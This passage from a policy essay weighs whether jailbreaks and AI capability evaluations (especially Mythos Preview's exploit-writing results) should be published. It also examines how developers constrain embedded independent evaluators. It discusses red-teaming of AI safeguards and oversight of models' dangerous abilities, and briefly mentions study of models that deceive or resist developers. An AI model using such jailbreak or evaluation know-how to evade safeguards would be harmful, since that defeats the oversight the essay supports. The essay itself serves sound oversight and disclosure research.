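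There is better evidence that jailbreaks help developers build safer models. OpenAI used jailbreaks from its automated search to strengthen GPT-5.6's safeguards. It reported that GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training methods along with internal and external testing. However, OpenAI could learn from these jailbreaks without anyone publishing them.

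Suppose that publishing a weakness in an open-weight model adds one unit of harm a day for 300 days. The developer learns from the publication and avoids the weakness in its next model, where it would have caused one unit a day for 400 days. Publication then prevents 100 more units of harm than it causes. A private report that taught the developer the same lesson would prevent the 400 units without adding the 300. Publication is better only if it reaches developers whom the finder wouldn't have told, or leads a developer to act on something it already knew.

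FAR.AI's results suggest that persuasion may be the more important of the two. FAR.AI says the defences that would have stopped its attacks are publicly described and already used by other companies. If so, the weaker developers had access to the knowledge but hadn't applied it well enough. They would learn little about building a defence from another published jailbreak, though the embarrassment might push them to use one.

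### Software figures that don't transfer

The waiting times of 28 and 63 days should not guide a decision about a jailbreak. They describe software vendors in the early 2000s, and even software has changed since then. Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome's median time to fix a flaw reported from outside was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Fixing a jailbreak is also different work, because the developer has to train or adjust a safeguard and check that it doesn't block too many honest users.

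Studies of attacks after publication are no better a source of numbers for AI safeguards. Software attackers often have to turn a description into an exploit, and Lbath and colleagues found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened, even with AI. A complete jailbreak is already a working exploit, because a reader can copy it straight into the model. The software compromise of publishing technical details but no exploit code is also harder to apply, because a detailed explanation of a jailbreak may be all a reader needs to use it.

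The rediscovery rates of 6% to 13% are also unsuitable, because they count only people who found the same flaw. A bounty company could provide better figures by publishing how many of its reports are duplicates and how often a new report defeats a safeguard the developer has just repaired.

The before-and-after design used to study the Zero Day Initiative's deadline would also work well for AI safeguards. A jailbreak bounty could announce a deadline for new reports and compare how long developers took to block jailbreaks reported before and after the announcement. If a jailbreak still worked when its deadline passed, the bounty could name the developer and say so without publishing the dangerous details. This would test whether embarrassment is enough to make developers act faster.

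## Publishing the results of AI capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into a network. Its result isn't a vulnerability, because the model may be working as its developer intended. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, became good at writing exploits without specific training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributed this to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching flaws. The model's developer, Anthropic, could not easily remove one of these abilities and keep the other.

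So there may be nothing to patch, but a developer can restrict who uses the model or add safeguards. Anthropic did both in June, when it released its next model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a few trusted partners.

A vulnerability report is mainly for the vendor, who can fix the flaw, but a capability result also matters to regulators, companies and members of the public who have to prepare for the model. Within a week of the Mythos announcement, the chair of the US Federal Reserve had warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model's risks, according to news reports that *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites. Disclosure policies written for flaws give little guidance on capability results. Transluce's policy, for example,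 covers security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws, and an ability that works as intended doesn't clearly belong to either category.

### The four parts of a result

An evaluator can publish some parts of a result and withhold others.

| Part | Benefit of publishing it | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The score | The public and regulators learn what the model can do | Misusers learn which model to try |
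| The test questions | Outsiders can judge whether the test measures what the evaluator says it does | Later models may learn the answers, which spoils the test |
| The method of drawing out the ability | Outsiders can repeat the test and see how hard the evaluator tried | Misusers can follow the same method |
| The model's outputs | Experts can judge the work for themselves | An output may itself be dangerous, such as a working exploit |

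Published questions spoil a test because AI models learn from text on the internet. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 100-question test unaided but has already seen the answers to half the questions. It gets those 50 right and solves 20 of the others, so it scores 70%. Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws and it occasionally referred to published walkthroughs. They preferred to test it on flaws nobody had found before, since it could not have read about those. Where that isn't possible, an evaluator can publish a few sample questions and keep the rest secret.

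The method matters because a low score may only mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says the institute limited each simulated attack to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so readers needed to know about the limit to see that the score was a minimum estimate of its ability.

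The model's outputs need the most care. If a model finds a real flaw during a test, the evaluator should treat its output like any other vulnerability report and tell the vendor before publishing it. The evaluator can still publish the score while the vendor works on a patch.

### Checking developers and helping misusers

The main argument for openness is that developers have mixed motives when they report results. A high score is good advertising, but evidence of a dangerous capability may attract regulators, so a developer may be tempted to overstate or understate what its model can do. Outsiders can correct such claims only if they see enough of the evidence.

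Published wording can leave out a developer's uncertainty, as in a dispute about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In August Anthropic published a report that described AI's effect on the pace of its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version. The central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of its main indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

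Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy, as the company described it in April, set a threshold at compressing two years of progress into one.

One reason to withhold scores is that a misuser could use them to choose a model. Scores help most with this when the model's answers are hard to judge. Someone who wants an exploit can easily try several models, because they can run each exploit to see whether it works. But a person seeking help with a biological weapon may be unable to tell good advice from bad, and would learn from expert-graded scores which model to trust. Publishing precise biology scores is therefore riskier than publishing precise cybersecurity scores, even if the two abilities are equally dangerous.

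A score is also less useful to people who want to misuse a model if they can't get access to that model. Anthropic published scores for Mythos Preview but offered the model only to selected partners. Rivals and thieves could still learn from the scores that the model was worth copying.

### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. It was the company's first for a model it had not made generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing safeguards for later ones, and that its safety policy had not required it to restrict access.

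Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published a post the same day with more detail on cybersecurity. It gave scores, described the test set-up in general terms, and reported that a thousand searches of the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 in total. It explained several flaws that vendors had already patched, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. To show how well the model wrote exploits, the researchers chose two flaws patched over a year earlier, because they thought publishing those exploits added no further risk.

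The researchers withheld nearly everything else, including technical details and often product names, because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

Even the published scores needed explaining, because different measures gave very different comparisons between models. In one test, the models tried to turn patched flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits. The post reported that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, the card gave success rates of 84% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6. The new model therefore had about 90 times as many successes by the first measure, but less than six times the success rate by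 the second.

The figures probably describe the same test. If Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, its 181 successes would be 72.4%, the summary's figure for complete success, and adding its 29 partial successes would give 84%. Opus 4.6 apparently got partway fairly often but almost never finished. Neither comparison is wrong, but readers need to know what counted as success and that the test left out some of the browser's normal defences, as a footnote to the post explained.

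Anthropic published hashes for some of the secret flaws and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash, or write a different document with the same hash. If Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can therefore use the hash to confirm that the company had it in April. Until then, the hash proves nothing about the document's contents, and the researchers conceded that the document could be empty.

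Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the post was 20 August. A promise like this makes exaggeration riskier, but it covers only the examples Anthropic chose. The larger claim, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, rested on a sample of 198 of its reports. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Outsiders couldn't repeat that review, though the later rise in disclosures by Glasswing firms makes the larger claim more believable.

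### What outside testers added

AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercises at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

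AISI could not say from these scores whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

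Other evaluators reached similar conclusions about the size of the improvement. According to Mosk's study of Glasswing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on an exploit-writing test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen public cybersecurity tests to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated, and found the model to be a major advance in writing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later confirmed in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this was the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

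AISI's post gave defenders most of what they needed without revealing any of the model's exploits. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who can access their systems and keep thorough logs. As in Culp's aspirin analogy, they could follow this advice without knowing how the attacks worked. Researchers who wanted to check Anthropic's claims needed much more. For them, a second evaluator's own tests made up for the missing outputs better than a longer statement from Anthropic would have.

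### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators often depend on the developer for access, and the developer can set conditions on what they publish. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. METR could examine the private evidence and publish its conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. Anthropic could still require narrow redactions of sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also noted.

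Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

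That last right is valuable because it at least lets readers tell well-supported public findings from ones they have to take on trust. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one fits best. Heavy redaction can still remove the reasons for a conclusion even when a ban on vetoes protects the conclusion itself.

Redactions don't always go this far. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the redacted material was not important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

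OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive or resist their developers, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

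Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail:

- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- It can announce which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.
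- The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot and will describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction, because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. The board committee will see those results, but regulators and the public may not.

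Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive, and Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

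Freedom to publish is of little use to evaluators who can't run the right tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, with the right to explain publicly the limits on their work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent it from reaching a definite finding. Apollo can at least explain those limits so that readers don't mistake an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

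### Which software findings apply

The figures on patch timing and the break-even ratio built on them don't apply here, because publication can't speed up a patch that nobody can write. Studies of attacks on published flaws apply only to outputs such as exploits.

Other developers may soon build models with the same ability, as AISI expected after testing Mythos Preview. This is roughly comparable to the rediscovery of a security flaw. Withholding a score protects people only while misusers have no other way to learn that such a model exists, so it does little once several public models can do the same thing.

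The findings on vendor pressure are the most likely to apply to AI evaluations. SCO patched its flaws when 8lgm announced that it would publish, and a developer may likewise improve its safeguards or its reporting if it expects outsiders to publish a worrying result. There is some evidence of this in METR (2026), which reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version as the two had discussed, though this was a change to a document rather than to a model. Altman made his promise after Anthropic had promised the same thing, which suggests that rivalry can also produce commitments, but the pilot's terms show that a company may deliver less than it promised.

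Evaluation results are most useful to regulators and customers before the developer has decided who gets the model. A short delay in publishing them is reasonable if the developer uses it to add safeguards or warn people who need to prepare. Delaying publication until after the release mainly protects the developer from criticism.

Pressure could also make the tests worse, just as deadlines sometimes make patches worse. An AI developer that expects trouble over a high score may put less effort into drawing out the ability being tested. Publishing the method, at least in outline, makes this harder to hide, because other evaluators can see how hard the developer tried and check whether more effort produces a higher score.
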